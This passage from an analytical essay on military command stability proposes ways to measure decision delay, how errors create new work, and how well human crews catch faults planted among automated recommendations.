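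That week, Trump, Xi and Putin also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). An opponent cannot easily verify any of these promises, because a person who approves everything in two seconds looks the same from outside as one who checks carefully.

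### Measuring how close a command is to its limit

A command could estimate its stability from exercise records. For each correction, observers would note when the error arose, when the staff acted and when the result reached them. The observers could then multiply the total delay, $d$, by the rate at which the staff removes the error, $k$, and compare the product $kd$ with the limits of 0.37 for overshoot and 1.57 for growing swings.

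To measure how errors create new work, observers would trace each new problem to the order that caused it. The average number of problems per order can hide how close a staff is to overload. Suppose a staff gets 12 problems back when it issues 60 orders an hour and 20 when it issues 70. The average at the higher rate is only 0.29 problems per order, but the ten extra orders brought eight extra problems, a ratio of 0.8. In the overload model, collapse begins when that ratio reaches 1. Observers could also add a small burst of work at several levels of load and time the staff's recovery, which should slow as the load nears the limit.

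The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, does not show how many errors they miss. A crew that rejects 20 of 1,000 recommendations may have caught every error or missed 80 more. Planting a known number of faults among the recommendations lets observers measure the share that the crew catches, but the sample has to be large. A crew that catches all 30 planted faults could still miss almost 10 per cent of such errors in the long run.

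No published exercise appears to have combined these measurements into an estimate of how close a command is to instability. The published results of the Air Force's DASH experiments do not trace the extra work that bad plans would have caused. McLennan-Smith's synchronisation study of headquarters staff came closer, but it did not measure returning errors.

Measurements from ordinary exercises can also be wrong. Umpires may report results sooner than they would arrive in combat, which makes the delay look too short. If the exercise follows a script, a wrong order creates only the problems that the script allows, so the number of new decisions per wrong order reflects the umpires' choices. A useful test would leave the consequences of mistakes unscripted and delay reports as much as combat would. Militaries may already have run such tests in secret, because an opponent would benefit from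 knowing the rate of orders at which a headquarters collapses.
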